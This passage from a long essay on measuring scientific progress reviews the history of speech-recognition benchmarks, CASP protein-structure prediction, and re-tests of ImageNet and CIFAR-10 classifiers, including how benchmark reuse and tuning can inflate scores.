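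His complaint about method was harder to dismiss. He compared the researchers to "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers" whose demonstrations added no reliable knowledge. Even an AI researcher who drafted a rebuttal conceded that the results of speech experiments were often obscure, because nobody had settled what a good experiment in computer science looked like. The researcher argued more convincingly that someone speaking to a computer can sensibly say only a limited range of things, and that a program can use those limits to work out the words.

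Bell Labs stopped its own work on speech recognition. In a retrospective with the same title as Pierce's letter, Furui (2015) recalls that the work resumed only several years later, when a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT took it up.

### Harpy and the 1976 target

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, was still willing to fund speech research after Pierce's letter, but it first asked a study group what a successful system would have to do. According to KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an anonymous online history, the group, led by Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University, first aimed for a system that could handle a 10,000-word vocabulary over the telephone by 1973. In its 1971 report, the group settled for about 1,000 words by 1976, with cooperative speakers in a quiet room and an artificial grammar that restricted what they could say.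 The system's rate of semantic errors, misunderstandings that would make it do the wrong thing, had to be below 10 percent.

One system from the resulting five-year programme met the target, though people sometimes describe the programme as a failure. Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy built the system, Harpy, at Carnegie Mellon and demonstrated it in September 1976 with a vocabulary of 1,011 words. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* gives its semantic error rate as 5 percent and its word error rate as 3 percent, and reports that it responded about ten times faster than expected.

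Reddy had a stake in this result, but he also reported that his group's other main system, Hearsay-II, had missed the target. It misunderstood about 16 percent of sentences with Harpy's grammar and 26 percent with a more complex one, even though the test sentences came from its training data. According to KubeDojo, the systems of two other contractors also missed the target.

Harpy was still far from a usable product. Its five test speakers each had to record 20 to 30 sentences so that the researchers could tune the system to their voices. Processing one sentence cost about $5. On strings of spoken digits, Harpy's error rate rose from 2 percent to 7 percent when it used general sound templates instead of ones made for each speaker, and to as much as 11 percent over the telephone.

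The target also had a weakness as a measure, because it fixed the vocabulary size but not how tightly the grammar could restrict the choice of words. Recognising 1,000 words is easy if the grammar allows only a few of them at each point in a sentence. Researchers at IBM later called vocabulary size "practically useless" as a measure of difficulty. They proposed instead using perplexity, which is roughly the number of plausible words at each step.

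DARPA did not fund a successor, and US government funding for speech recognition almost disappeared between 1975 and 1986. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, blames Pierce's criticisms for this loss of funding. They cannot be the whole explanation, since DARPA launched its programme after he had made them.

DARPA had a clear target and a contractor met it with Harpy, but the funding still stopped. This also fits poorly with the idea that fields lose their funders' trust because nobody can measure their results. The funding may have stopped because the target was much narrower than what a military sponsor would want, which is a machine that can understand people in ordinary conditions.

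### How the common task method works

Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s, basing it on what became known as the common task method. Church thinks a programme could not have won funding in America at the time without this emphasis on evaluation.

The sponsor and the researchers first agree on a task whose results a program can score, such as writing down the words in a recording. They publish the scoring software so every laboratory counts errors the same way. The usual measure for speech is word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a correct transcript. If someone says "send the two ships north" and the system writes "send two chips north", one word is missing and one is wrong out of five, so the error rate is 40 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent because extra words count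 as errors.

The software has to line up the two texts before it can count errors. An early program from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, gave 4 penalty points for a wrong word and 3 for a missing or extra one, then chose the alignment with the lowest total. A missing word plus an extra one added 6 points, compared with 4 for a single wrong word, so the program was less likely to count one mistake as two.

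All the laboratories receive the same training recordings with correct transcripts, while the organisers hold back other recordings for the test. Each laboratory then runs its system on these and sends the output to NIST, which has no system of its own to promote. Afterwards the participants meet and explain their methods, so each group can adopt techniques that worked for others.

The first test was less strict than this. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) describes the arrangements for two participants, Carnegie Mellon and the contractor BBN. They received training recordings of sentences about managing naval resources, then the test recordings in the last week of February. Each laboratory could use its own scoring software and reported its own results, which the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) analysed afterwards.

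The rules barred the laboratories from tuning their systems on the test recordings but let them reuse the recordings to compare grammars, algorithms and system designs. Pallett acknowledged that such extensive reuse amounted to training on the test. In some cases the laboratories had also fitted their grammars to a fixed set of sentences that included the test sentences. So early scores could have been inflated even though everyone followed the rules.

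The test was also small. The organisers had planned to use 1,200 sentences for systems that had to recognise speech from any speaker and another 1,200 for systems trained on particular speakers, but they cut each set to 100 to save processing time. With 100 sentences, a score of about 80 percent typically varies by 4 points either way by chance, so the test could not reliably show a small improvement.

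Visitors also read sentences aloud at each site, in a test meant to resemble ordinary use. The systems were so slow that they recognised only three to five sentences in half an hour. This was better evidence of their readiness for customers than an error rate would have been. DARPA repeated the benchmark tests in October 1987, in June 1988 and twice in 1989.

### Liberman's explanation

In a 2015 lecture, Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, gave three reasons for the method's success. First, it persuaded funders to start paying because a researcher could not easily win a blind test with a glamorous demonstration, and to keep paying because they could see error rates fall. Second, because scoring was automatic and the software was public, researchers who had resisted occasional official tests began to test their own systems every day. Third, common data and a common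 measure gave the laboratories a shared culture, which attracted groups that DARPA did not fund.

Daily self-testing is probably the most important of these for the argument about slow fields. Viral load let HIV researchers judge a drug after 24 weeks, whereas a speech researcher could try an idea and have a score within a day. Liberman also observed that progress under the method usually comes from many small improvements, with error rates falling by a roughly constant percentage each year until they approach a floor set by the task and the data. Selection error would be especially harmful in a field that progresses this way.

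Liberman also gives an example from image recognition. On a shared set of photographs of house numbers, the error rate in recognising digits fell from 36.7 percent in 2011 to 1.92 percent in 2015, or by about half every year. The starting figure exaggerates the trend because it belongs to the weakest of several methods tested in 2011. The best had an error rate of about 9 percent, which implies a fall of about a third every year. That is still fast, but deep neural networks became dominant in image recognition during the same period, so the figures cannot show how much the shared test contributed.

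Liberman has also proposed the common task method for Alzheimer's research. Researchers could use a shared test to compare how well their methods detect the disease, or predict its course, from the same patient data. The test would be most practical where records already cover the patients' later decline, since otherwise organisers would have to wait years to score predictions. But it would not give drug developers the surrogate endpoint they lack, because a good predictor can be a poor target for treatment, as extra heartbeats were.

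Liberman saw this history firsthand, but he also advocates for the method. He founded the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the kind of shared data the method requires.

### Other causes of the improvement

The most important technical idea in speech recognition was older than Wayne's programme. In the 1970s Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM, which had no DARPA funding, began to treat recognition as a problem of probability. Their system looked for the most probable sequence of words given the sound. It combined an estimate of how likely the words were to occur in English with an estimate of how likely someone saying them was to produce that sound. The researchers calculated both from data instead of having linguists set them by hand.

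According to KubeDojo, Jelinek recalled a comparison in which this change raised accuracy from 35 to 75 percent, though the exact conditions are unclear. James Baker had built a related statistical system, Dragon, at Carnegie Mellon by 1974. So the shared test cannot have produced the statistical approach, but it may have helped it spread by showing that it worked. At the main conference on computational linguistics, one of 39 papers used statistical methods in 1990, compared with 48 of 62 in 2003.

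In *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, Reddy, Baker and a colleague later reviewed four decades of the field and named statistical machine learning, supported by computing power and large amounts of training data, as the main force behind its progress. They also called shared recordings critical. The effect of comparing systems is difficult to separate from the effect of having more data, because the same recordings provided both the test and extra training material. A laboratory that joined the common task would have improved from the extra data even if nobody had published a ranking.

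Computing power mattered even more for the products the public saw. Baker's company took 15 years to develop Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program. Throughout, the company aimed to build the best recogniser that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day. The review attributes the product's success to a better balance between cost and performance rather than to lower error rates than its rivals had.

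In the 1970s Reddy attributed the field's slow progress to the difficulty of the problem. The designer of a speech system faced 10 to 15 decisions with 3 to 10 options each, which made between a million and a hundred million possible systems. The choices interacted, so researchers could not test one without building a complete system around it. On this view, progress would have been slow however good the measure was. But a precise test that is easy to run is particularly useful in a search this large, because researchers can try more combinations and are less likely to discard a good one by mistake.

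Even with a shared test, the field could look stalled. Church and Liberman describe surveys from 1997 and 2003; each time, speech experts expected various results in about a decade. In the early 2000s, Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research* reported that systems still had word error rates of 25 to 30 percent on telephone conversations and did much worse on meetings recorded from a few feet away. DARPA responded with a programme to cut the error rate for conversation to a fifth of that level within five years.

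Part of the explanation is that researchers kept moving to harder material, from read sentences with a limited vocabulary to spontaneous conversation, and error rates rose with each move. Someone who compared only the latest headline figures would have missed much of the improvement. The surveys suggest that progress can seem slow even with a good measure, since users and experts may be waiting for something beyond the current test.

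On this evidence, the shared test was probably the main reason that US funding returned and that laboratories could tell which methods to copy. The history does not show how much more slowly the field would have progressed with the same computers, data and statistical methods but no shared test.

### Did the 1987 benchmark cause a funding winter?

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) gives almost the reverse of Liberman's account. On DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, the most advanced AI could not beat supposedly "dumb" statistical methods. According to Quanta, this poor result helped bring on an AI winter, and interest and funding dwindled for 25 years, until a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012.

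This does not fit speech recognition well. The 1987 benchmark, presumably the one Pallett described, came at the end of speech's funding winter. DARPA kept testing, and in the early 1990s it commissioned a larger collection of recordings to replace the first. One of the statistical systems was also a success for the leading AI laboratories. Carnegie Mellon, which had tried both hand-built knowledge and statistical learning, demonstrated its statistical system, Sphinx, in 1987. Reddy's *Speech Research at Carnegie Mellon* describes Sphinx as the first system to recognise large-vocabulary continuous speech accurately from any speaker.

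Quanta's account is more plausible for other parts of AI, especially research based on hand-written rules. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) records that DARPA provided most US support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s, but moved from basic research at a few centres towards applied work with military uses. A benchmark could have contributed to that shift by making one approach look better than another. If so, the same test would have shifted money to statistical speech recognition from its rivals.

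Such a shift can be a mistake if the losing approach needs more time. Church and Liberman suggest that neural networks were held back earlier by slow hardware and by results that other researchers could not reproduce, which made good ideas easy to dismiss. They think shared benchmarks later helped neural networks by letting sceptics check them. A benchmark can therefore help or harm a new method, depending partly on whether the method is ready to compete when the test takes place.

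### The limits of word error rate

Word error rate gives every word the same weight. A system that drops "not" from an instruction gets the same penalty as one that drops "the", although only the first mistake reverses the meaning. The semantic error rate that DARPA used in the 1970s was closer to what a user wants, but each new task needed its own definition of a correct response. Word error rate works on any recording with a transcript, so the field gained a measure that was more general and easier to apply, though less closely tied to its goal.

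In 2016 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity on Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations between strangers. Its word error rate was about 6 percent, about the same as that of professional transcribers. Error rates had been 25 to 30 percent in the early 2000s, so this was a large gain in true capability, though it took far longer than the five years DARPA had hoped for. But the result covered only one kind of conversation under fairly good conditions. Microsoft (2017) called parity a moving target, because the task would widen to include talk among friends, meetings with several speakers and distant microphones. In CHiME-5, a 2018 competition on recordings of dinner parties, even the best systems had word error rates above 40 percent.

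Researchers kept reusing the same few test sets, partly because these were cheap, had few restrictions on use and came with baselines. They paid less attention to strongly accented, hesitant or emotional speech. Church and Liberman call benchmark performance "unrealistically rosy" because designers often draw the training and test recordings from the same population, whereas real users may sound quite different.

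A 2026 study by the voice-AI company Hume and the AI platform Hugging Face, *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, found that some systems had also learned the quirks of particular benchmarks. The researchers, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, tested 11 openly available models on two public datasets, VoxPopuli (European Parliament speeches) and LibriSpeech (audiobook readings). They looked for cases where a model gave the benchmark's official answer even though the audio did not support it.

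In one VoxPopuli recording, a speaker begins with "Thank you, Mr President", but the official transcript omits "Thank you". Six of the 11 models omitted it too. When a speech synthesiser read the full sentence in an imitation of the speaker's voice, five models still dropped the words. One did when the synthesiser imitated a parliamentary speaker recorded after the models' training had ended, and none did when it used a generic voice. So all the models could transcribe the words, but some left them out only when the audio resembled the benchmark.

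Two further tests supported the same conclusion. When the researchers silenced the numbers in LibriSpeech recordings, some top-scoring models still supplied the right number roughly 30 to 40 percent of the time. Several did so less often on newly collected recordings, which suggests that they were not just guessing from context. The two datasets also differ in whether they abbreviate "Mister" or spell it out. Some models matched the dataset's spelling about 90 percent of the time, though the two spellings sound identical.

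The researchers flagged possible errors in the official transcripts of 40 percent of the VoxPopuli clips they analysed, affecting about 3 percent of all words. The models that showed signs of tuning repeated these errors 18 to 30 percent of the time. If that rate applies evenly to the affected words, copying the errors would lower a model's word error rate by about 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. That is small compared with the progress since the early 2000s, but it could easily change the order of models near the top of a leaderboard. A perfect transcriber would have an error rate of about 3 percent on these clips, so a much lower score would be suspicious.

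Hume has a commercial interest in these findings because it promotes its own benchmark, which uses withheld recordings, as part of the remedy. The researchers used a group of other models to find the transcript errors and had people check only a sample. But they published their scripts and the models' raw output, so others can repeat the analysis. Hugging Face's public leaderboard for speech recognition now reports two of these checks alongside word error rates and includes withheld test sets.

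## Protein structure prediction: a field with a blind test

Speech laboratories reused the same few test sets until some systems had learned their quirks. Researchers who predict the shapes of proteins have had a stricter test since 1994. Each round has new questions, and the answers are still unpublished when predictions are due. The field's biggest gains came more than 20 years after the test began, so a robust measure was not enough to make the field advance quickly.

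A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Christian Anfinsen, who shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, proposed that the sequence of amino acids fully determines the shape, so in principle a computer could work out the shape from the sequence. But a typical protein has perhaps 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, too many for a computer to try them all. Laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography can take years to find the shape of a single protein. *AlphaFold* (2020), an announcement from DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, lists about 180 million known protein sequences but only about 170,000 known structures.

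### How CASP works

John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) in 1994, and it has run every two years since. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures they are about to solve, or have solved but not yet made public, and send the sequences to the competing teams. In the 2020 round, teams typically had three weeks to reply and automatic servers had 72 hours (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). Independent assessors then compared the predictions with the experimental structures.

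A team cannot train on answers that are not public, and tuning a method to old proteins helps only if it also improves predictions for new ones. The organisers publish every prediction, so a team can't report only its successes. Luck can still affect the results, because teams may submit five models of each protein and DeepMind's chart of past winners counts the best of the five, which nobody can identify until the answer is public. *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14* (Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues, 2021) avoided this by ranking teams on the model that each had put first.

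Each round uses new proteins, which may be easier or harder than the last round's, so scores from different rounds are harder to compare than scores on a fixed benchmark.

### The GDT score

CASP's main score is the Global Distance Test (GDT), which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted structure over the experimental one and compares the positions of one carbon atom in each amino acid. It calculates the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions, and averages the four percentages. An ångström is a tenth of a nanometre, roughly the width of an atom.

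Suppose a protein has 100 amino acids. If 40 of the atoms are within 1 ångström of the right place, 60 within 2, 80 within 4 and all 100 within 8, the score is (40 + 60 + 80 + 100) / 4 = 70.

One badly placed region has a limited effect on the score. If a model has 90 atoms exactly right and the other 10, in a loose tail, are 30 ångströms from their true positions, its GDT is 90. Its root-mean-square error is about 9.5 ångströms, which would make the whole model look poor.

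A prediction that scores below 20 is mostly random. Above 50 the overall fold is usually right, and above 80 most of the details are too. Moult considers a score of about 90 comparable to laboratory experiments, which contain errors of their own. GDT ignores the side chains that branch off the protein's backbone, so assessors combine it with other scores.

### Scores from 1994 to 2020

In 1996 the best models scored below 20 on hard proteins but already above 80 on easy ones, for which researchers could use the known structures of several relatives as templates. Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* gives the best median score across all proteins in several rounds. The figures for the hardest proteins come from AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) for 2016 and 2018, and from DeepMind for 2020.

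| Round | Best median, all proteins | Best median, hardest proteins |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 47 | |
| 2002 | about 60 | |
| 2016 | about 60 | about 40 |
| 2018 | more than 10% higher | just under 60 |
| 2020 | 92.4 | 87.0 |

The field was also stuck on predicting which pairs of amino acids touch in the folded protein, an important part of the problem that CASP scored separately. From 2000 to 2014, the best methods got only around 20 percent of their most confident long-range predictions right, even though the amount of relevant sequence data grew enormously. So the field does not seem to have made much progress that the flat scores of those years didn't reflect.

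The recovery began before DeepMind entered. According to CASP's own history, the precision of the best contact predictor rose from 27 percent in 2014 to 47 percent in 2016, and 26 methods beat the previous record. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this to better statistical methods. Models of proteins with known relatives also improved more in those two years than in the previous ten.

DeepMind first competed in 2018 and won with AlphaFold, which used deep learning. The average score for the best model of each of the hardest proteins, from any team, rose from 52.9 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018. Pereira and colleagues credit AlphaFold alone with an average of 70 on very difficult proteins. Published figures for the 2018 round differ by more than ten points, depending on which proteins and models they include.

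In 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the targets, and other teams beat it on only four of 96. The improvement was also useful outside the contest. AlphaFold's models helped experimenters solve four structures, and Andrei Lupas, a CASP assessor, said they had settled one that his group had been stuck on for almost a decade.

Some scientists object that AlphaFold has not solved the "protein folding problem", because it predicts the final shape without explaining how the chain folds into it. GDT measures only the accuracy of the predicted shape.

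### What CASP had to change

Once predictions were about as accurate as experiments, a low score could mean that the experiment was wrong. CASP assessor Daniel Rigden examined 105 amino acids in seven proteins where the best models disagreed with the crystal structure. Sixty-four of them lay close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which had probably pushed them out of their natural position. Pereira and colleagues added a score that could reward a model for having a more plausible backbone than the experimental structure.

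A blind test protects against leaked answers, but methods that do well on it can still fail when the cases change. CASP had a category for programs that estimate how accurate a predicted structure, or model, is, and the best of them seemed good enough to choose among rival models. In 2020 the CASP community used such programs on models of ten coronavirus proteins whose structures nobody knew. Their estimates mostly conflicted. When experimenters later solved two of the structures, AlphaFold's models were by far the most accurate, but only one program had ranked an AlphaFold model first, and for only one protein. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect that the programs failed to pick out AlphaFold's models because they were too unlike the others. This resembles extremal Goodhart, since the programs had done well on models of ordinary quality but failed on much better ones.

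In 2022 progress moved to complexes, in which several proteins bind together. The accuracy of the predicted contacts between them almost doubled as teams adapted AlphaFold's methods. For single proteins, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment*, found that by 2024 the field got none of the folds wrong and had improved only subtly since 2022. The benchmark was saturated because the problem was nearly solved. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, think that scores for most single proteins had reached the limit set by experimental error.

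Predictions of protein complexes still fell short of that limit. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that the best average score for ordinary complexes rose from 0.55 to 0.59 out of a possible 1, though some of that rise may reflect easier targets. More than 30 percent of the targets were very hard, especially antibodies bound to the molecules they recognise, and each team predicted only about a quarter of these correctly.

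The organisers responded by making the test harder. In 2024 they began to withhold how many copies of each protein a complex contains, which biologists may not know either. For the 2026 round, CASP (2026) described a "performance plateau" and chose categories where deep learning had not yet worked well. The organisers gave antibody complexes their own category and focused the single-protein tests on difficult cases, such as viral proteins and very large ones.

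Teams presented the 2026 results in Rome at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects among their predictions. These rankings don't show how close any team came to the experimental structures, so they can't show whether the plateau has ended.

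### Was a good measure enough?

In *3D assessment*, their slides for the 2020 conference, Kinch, Kryshtafovych and colleagues remarked that it took 26 years to "solve" the folding problem. The test was blind throughout. Jason Wei claims that AI will solve whatever is solvable and easy to verify. His claim fits the outcome but cannot explain the timing, because predicted structures were as easy to verify in 2004 as in 2020.

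RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds into complicated shapes, offers a more direct comparison. CASP added it in 2022, with the same blind procedure and GDT among its scores. In 2024 deep learning was still no better than older methods, and almost every prediction was poor unless researchers already knew a related structure. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is probably a lack of training data. The public archive released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024, whereas AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 protein structures. RNA may also be a harder problem, and there have been only two rounds. Still, RNA prediction has not matched protein prediction, which came close to experimental accuracy under much the same measure.

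Data was not enough either, since contact prediction had stalled for 14 years while the number of known sequences grew. Predicting protein structures also required better methods, and perhaps a different way of organising research. In their 2021 overview, Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that the other teams together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but spread across small competing groups. They blame this partly on how the United States funds research.

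Researchers also could not tell from the measure which part of the problem to work on. In 2008, CASP added a category for refining rough models, in the belief that simulating the forces between atoms would be essential for high accuracy. By 2020, only four methods improved their starting models on average, and none came near the accuracy of the models AlphaFold produced directly.

Still, when the breakthrough came, nobody had to take a company's word for it, as funders of speech research had once had to do with demonstrations. CASP's organisers announced it on the day the 2020 conference opened, in *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). CASP's results also showed rivals which methods to copy. DeepMind published full details of its 2018 system only many months after that year's conference, yet by 2020 the second-best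 team had surpassed that system. DeepMind's 2018 entry had itself drawn directly on ideas from earlier CASP teams.

It is less clear that CASP gave AlphaFold's developers something to optimise. A contest with about a hundred proteins every two years is far too small and infrequent for training. The developers trained on the archive of solved structures, and they could hold some back to score a new design whenever they liked. Experimental biologists had built that archive for their own purposes and would have done so without a contest. CASP supplied an agreed definition of success and a result that outsiders would believe. That probably sped up progress in the final years, though there is no comparable field without such a test to show by how much.

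Even a test as respected as CASP needs sponsors. The US National Institutes of Health helped to pay for it for years. In July 2025, boboviz (2025), a user of a protein-folding forum, quoted a report by the news site STAT that Google DeepMind, a past winner, would make a one-time gift to keep CASP going for about 12 months. Because the answers are secret, a sponsor could gain only a limited advantage, but it could still influence which problems CASP includes.

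### From structures to drugs

In DeepMind's 2020 announcement, Arthur Levinson, a former chief executive of the drug company Genentech, said such advances held much promise for speeding up drug discovery. But a drug succeeds only if it helps patients, and showing that can take years unless researchers have a surrogate endpoint they trust.

It is too early to see much effect from AlphaFold in trial success rates. DeepMind released the code for the 2020 version in 2021, and a new drug commonly takes a decade or more from first research to approval, so work on most drugs that finished trials by 2026 began before researchers had the code. Meng Xiangfei, chief scientist of the Tianjin centre, told Xinhua that the team's models had already brought real progress in screening antibody drugs, but Xinhua's report gives no figures and Meng helped to lead the project.

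Recent evidence covers earlier steps. In 2024 the drug companies Roche and Idorsia gave CASP 228 unpublished structures of small molecules bound to proteins. AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, placed the typical molecule with an error of just over 1 ångström. Specialists usually count an error under 2.5 as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues think a chemist deciding what to make next would want an error of about 1, which only around half of the predictions achieved. Accuracy falls sharply on unfamiliar complexes, and these were fairly easy cases because the proteins were well-known drug targets and the public archive already held similar complexes.

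Predictions of how tightly each molecule binds were much worse. The better methods had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the measured values, which means they could pick the tighter binder of two molecules about 71 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The organisers then gave the teams the experimental structures and asked them to try again, but the predictions did not improve, so inaccurate structures were not what limited them, at least at this step.

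Tight binding would not guarantee a successful drug either, because a drug can work as intended and still harm patients, as encainide and flecainide did.

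## Image classification and recommender systems: what re-testing found

Unlike CASP's organisers, who set new questions every two years, researchers in image classification used the same test photographs for almost a decade. This should have made the test a less reliable measure of progress. A re-test in 2019 found that their models did much worse on new photographs, but that the ranking of the models and the gains between them remained similar. In the same year, a re-test of recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, found that most of the gains it checked disappeared once simple older methods were properly tuned.

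### ImageNet and the reused test set

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs that people have labelled by subject. In the version used for competitions, a system must assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds. A system's top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which its first choice is right, and its top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right category is among its first five choices. Quanta Magazine credits the 2012 victory of AlexNet, an eight-layer neural network, with starting the deep learning revolution. Many researchers first tried their ideas on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories such as frogs and trucks.

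A test score is a fair estimate of a model's performance on new data only if the test played no part in choosing the model. Statisticians therefore advise researchers to keep the test set hidden while they develop their models, but machine learning researchers put theirs on the internet and often tuned their models on it directly. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because by statistical standards they should not have worked. More than 15,000 papers report results on the image benchmark CIFAR-10, and each may have involved many unreported attempts, so some of the apparent progress could have been limited to those particular images.

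### New photographs by the original procedure

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by repeating the steps used to create the original test sets. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period. They paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed the right subject, using nearly the same instructions as the original project, and kept 10,000. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the same source as the originals. Two graduate students on the team labelled them, because students had labelled the first set.

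A model could score lower on the new images because of chance, because the new images were harder, or because years of tuning had fitted it to the old ones. With 10,000 images, chance could explain a drop of about one percentage point at most. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. Later models came from more years of tuning on the same images, so they should have lost the most if tuning was the cause.

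The table gives top-1 accuracy on ImageNet for some of the models, with their ranks among more than 60.

| Model | Original images | New images | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (not a neural network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

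On new test photographs, accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points for ImageNet and 3 to 15 for CIFAR-10. The best model's top-5 accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 96 to 90 percent, close to the 89 percent that won the 2013 competition, which is a loss equivalent to about five years of progress. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the gaps between them did not shrink. PNASNet was 26.4 points better than AlexNet on the old photographs and 28.2 points better on the new ones.

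CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern more strongly. The best model led an early neural network by 9.9 points on the old images and by 18.0 on the new ones. CIFAR-10 is small enough for almost anyone to experiment with, so researchers had probably tuned models on it more than on ImageNet. Even so, later models lost less accuracy on the new images than earlier models did.

Recht and colleagues inferred that better models are also more robust to a change of images. A mathematical sketch in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* suggests a simpler reading. It gives each model a skill s and each image a difficulty, where difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model's accuracy is then

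Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. If the new images are harder by a fixed amount, every model moves the same distance along the scale inside Φ. That costs a strong model fewer percentage points, because fewer images are borderline for it.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this almost exactly. The early network's accuracy fell from 88.5 to 77.5 percent and the best model's from 98.4 to 95.5, both shifts of about 0.45 on that scale. On ImageNet, the shift was 0.32 for AlexNet and 0.36 for PNASNet. So harder images can explain most of the results without assuming that later models were more robust. PNASNet's slightly larger shift could reflect slight overfitting, or a wider spread of difficulty among the new photographs.

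### How small choices changed the score

The new photographs were harder to classify even though the researchers had tried to match the old ones. They recorded what fraction of workers picked each photograph as an example of its category and built three test sets using different cut-offs. All three contained correctly labelled Flickr photographs that most workers had accepted.

| How the researchers chose photographs | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
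|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked them | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often picked in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

Accuracy differs by about 14 points between the strictest and loosest sets, which is as much as it varies among all the neural networks that came after AlexNet. Whether a model classifies photographs as accurately as a person therefore depends heavily on the choice of photographs.

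Noise may also have made the matched set harder than it appeared. Only about ten workers judged each new photograph, so some photographs were rated clearer than they were because of which workers happened to see them. Selecting photographs by these ratings favors the overrated ones, which is an example of regressional Goodhart in the re-test itself.

The experiment could not rule out that years of tuning against the same test photographs had raised all the models' scores by the same amount, since that would not change their ranking. Testing for that would require photographs that the original creators had set aside at random and kept hidden, and nobody seems to have done this for either dataset.

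### Why rankings held when scores did not

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* offers two possible reasons why heavy reuse of test sets did little damage. The first is based on the Ladder, a method for running leaderboards that Hardt devised with Avrim Blum. It reports a new score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best, so competitors learn little about the test set from failed attempts. Researchers may do something similar without planning to, if they mostly build on methods that set a new record. The second is that the models people train may be too similar for many of them to fit one test set by luck. The neural networks tested on CIFAR-10 made many of the same mistakes, but the experiment gave little reason to prefer either explanation.

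Later work found that model rankings hold even when the images are very different. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the same size as ImageNet but different in almost every other way, using noisy material from the web. They trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on earlier designs by a similar amount.

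In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) accepts that researchers may overfit to benchmarks and that scores can misrepresent what models can do. Hardt argues that a benchmark's lasting scientific product is its ranking, because accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets. A ranking is enough for a researcher choosing which design to build on, but a hospital or carmaker also needs to know how often a system will be wrong.

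The ImageNet models had all learned from the same training images, so differences in score mostly reflected differences in method. Language models learn from enormous collections of web text, and outsiders usually don't know what those contain. Hardt compares this to a weaker student passing an exam by cramming. The proposed remedy is to give every model the same extra training on the task before testing it, which evens out the preparation. But this measures how good a model could become at the task, and someone who plans to use the model as it is may care more about its current performance.

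Language models also do many different tasks, and benchmarks often combine the results into one ranking. Suppose a benchmark adds up each model's ranks on three tasks, and the lowest total wins. Model A beats model B on the first two tasks but loses on the third, so A gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, B gets 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, and A wins. Then two weak models join. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 while B's stays at 5, so B now wins, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can reorder the leaders in this way, and that the problem gets worse as the tasks become more varied.

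### Grade-school mathematics with new questions

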